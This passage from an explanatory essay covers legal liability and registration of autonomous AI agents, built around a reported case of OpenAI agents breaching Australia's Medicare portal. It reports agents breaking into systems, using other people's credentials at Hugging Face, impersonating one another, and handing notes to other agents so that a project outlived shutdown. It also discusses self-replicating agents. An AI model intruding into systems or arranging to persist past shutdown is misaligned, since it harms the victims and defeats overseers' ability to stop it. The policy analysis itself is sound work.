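OpenAI says it spends more than that every day reviewing its agents' past behaviour, according to Information Age. A court could count violations differently, and an order for OpenAI to change its testing or give up profits might cost the company far more than the penalties.

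### The same breach by an AI-run company

The Medicare breach could have happened in a much smaller business. Suppose an AI-run company sells reports on health spending. It has one owner, limited liability and A$50,000, and its AI agent runs on a model rented from a large developer. A customer orders a report on skin medicines, and the agent breaks into the same portal. Investigating and repairing the damage costs the Australian government A$2 million.

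| | OpenAI's breach | The AI-run company's breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who would discover it? | OpenAI, by reviewing old runs | Perhaps nobody |
| Who could be sued? | OpenAI | The company; the owner or the developer only in some circumstances |
| Who could be questioned? | Executives and engineers | The owner, who may know nothing about the job, and the developer's staff |
| Who could be ordered to stop? | OpenAI | The company, its owner, the developer and the firm that hosts the agent |

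The first row may matter most. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI had the staff and computing power to search billions of runs, and the attack on Hugging Face gave it a reason to look. The small company might keep no useful records, and it would have little reason to search for a breach that could bankrupt it.

If Australia did find out, it could win its case and still be A$1.95 million short. Under Delaware's draft, Australia might recover more from the owner, because the company had too little capital for its business. A company without members, as Bayern imagines, would have no owner to pursue. The developer has money, but Australia would need a legal ground for making it pay, such as a defect in the model.

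It would also be harder to question the owner of a company worth A$50,000, who could stay abroad and let the company fail. OpenAI, by contrast, sent a senior executive to Sydney partly to repair its relationship with the government of a country where it hopes to do business.

Stopping the agent might be easier, because the developer could cut off its access to the model and the host could disconnect it. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own model and research systems, so stopping them depended much more on OpenAI. A law on AI-run companies could require developers and hosts to act promptly on a court order, even if no one could find the owner.

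### Registering every agent

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each AI system as a legal object, much like a piece of property, tied to at least one identified legal person who must answer for it. They argue that current technical systems can confirm that an agent has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under their proposal, software would check the agent's actions against its legal terms as it worked, and a "legal kill switch" could end its authority. Organisations would admit only registered agents to their systems.

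Registration would make the agent traceable without making it a legal person. In the Medicare case, investigators could have used a registration number attached to the agent's requests to trace them directly to OpenAI. Registration alone would not have paid for any damage, so the register would also need to record insurance or a guarantee to protect victims of the AI-run company.

Registration would have helped Hugging Face much less. The agents there used other people's credentials, so they would not have needed to present their own registration. Registration could still make intrusions easier to notice if websites turned away unidentified agents, because any agent that got in would have to be registered or pretending to be someone else. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that participants outside the system are one of its limits.

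The agents on OpenAI's message board had a similar problem with identity. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not who had authorised that agent. A public register could provide that information. It would work only if people checked it, however, and Wijk and colleagues found an agent that appeared to act on a signed message without verifying the signature.

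Registration also requires deciding what counts as one agent. OpenAI's 1,200 agents were mostly copies of a single model, and each ran for hours or days. Registering each one separately would help investigators work out which copy did what, but would create an enormous register. A single entry for the whole test would be enough to identify whom to sue, which is the more urgent question for most victims. Companies could keep the detailed records themselves.

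### When the owner is gone

An agent can keep working after its owner dies. It will usually still have a legal owner, because software and bank accounts pass to heirs like other property. But the heirs may not know the agent exists, or may not have the password.

Suppose the agent translates documents for $500 a month and pays $300 a month for its computing. Nobody needs to look after it, and after five years it has saved $12,000. It then breaks into a hospital's computers and causes $2 million of damage. If a court seized the agent's account, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, it could recover less than 1% of the loss.

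A register could reduce this risk if entries expired every year unless a living person or an active company renewed them. The dead owner's entry would lapse within 12 months, and the host would then have to disconnect the agent. The register could also name a successor, who would receive the means to shut the agent down. Owners of AI-run companies would need a similar rule for when a company dissolves, since its agent could otherwise keep running on a prepaid server.

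Expiry would work only while agents depended on hosts that obeyed the rule. Blycha and colleagues worry about unregistered agents that can copy themselves, and cite an October 2026 article by Anthropic's security researchers titled *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*. If an agent could copy itself to ordinary computers, authorities would have to find the copies as well as disconnect the original, and some copies might be on computers whose owners did not know about them.

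An agent's work can also continue even if the model is never copied. On OpenAI's message board, the agent that started the main discussion passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. The second agent went on to direct hundreds of others. A later group of agents rediscovered the board after most of the original ones had stopped. To end such a project, an order to shut down one agent would also have to cover the notes, files and passwords the agent had left where others could find them.
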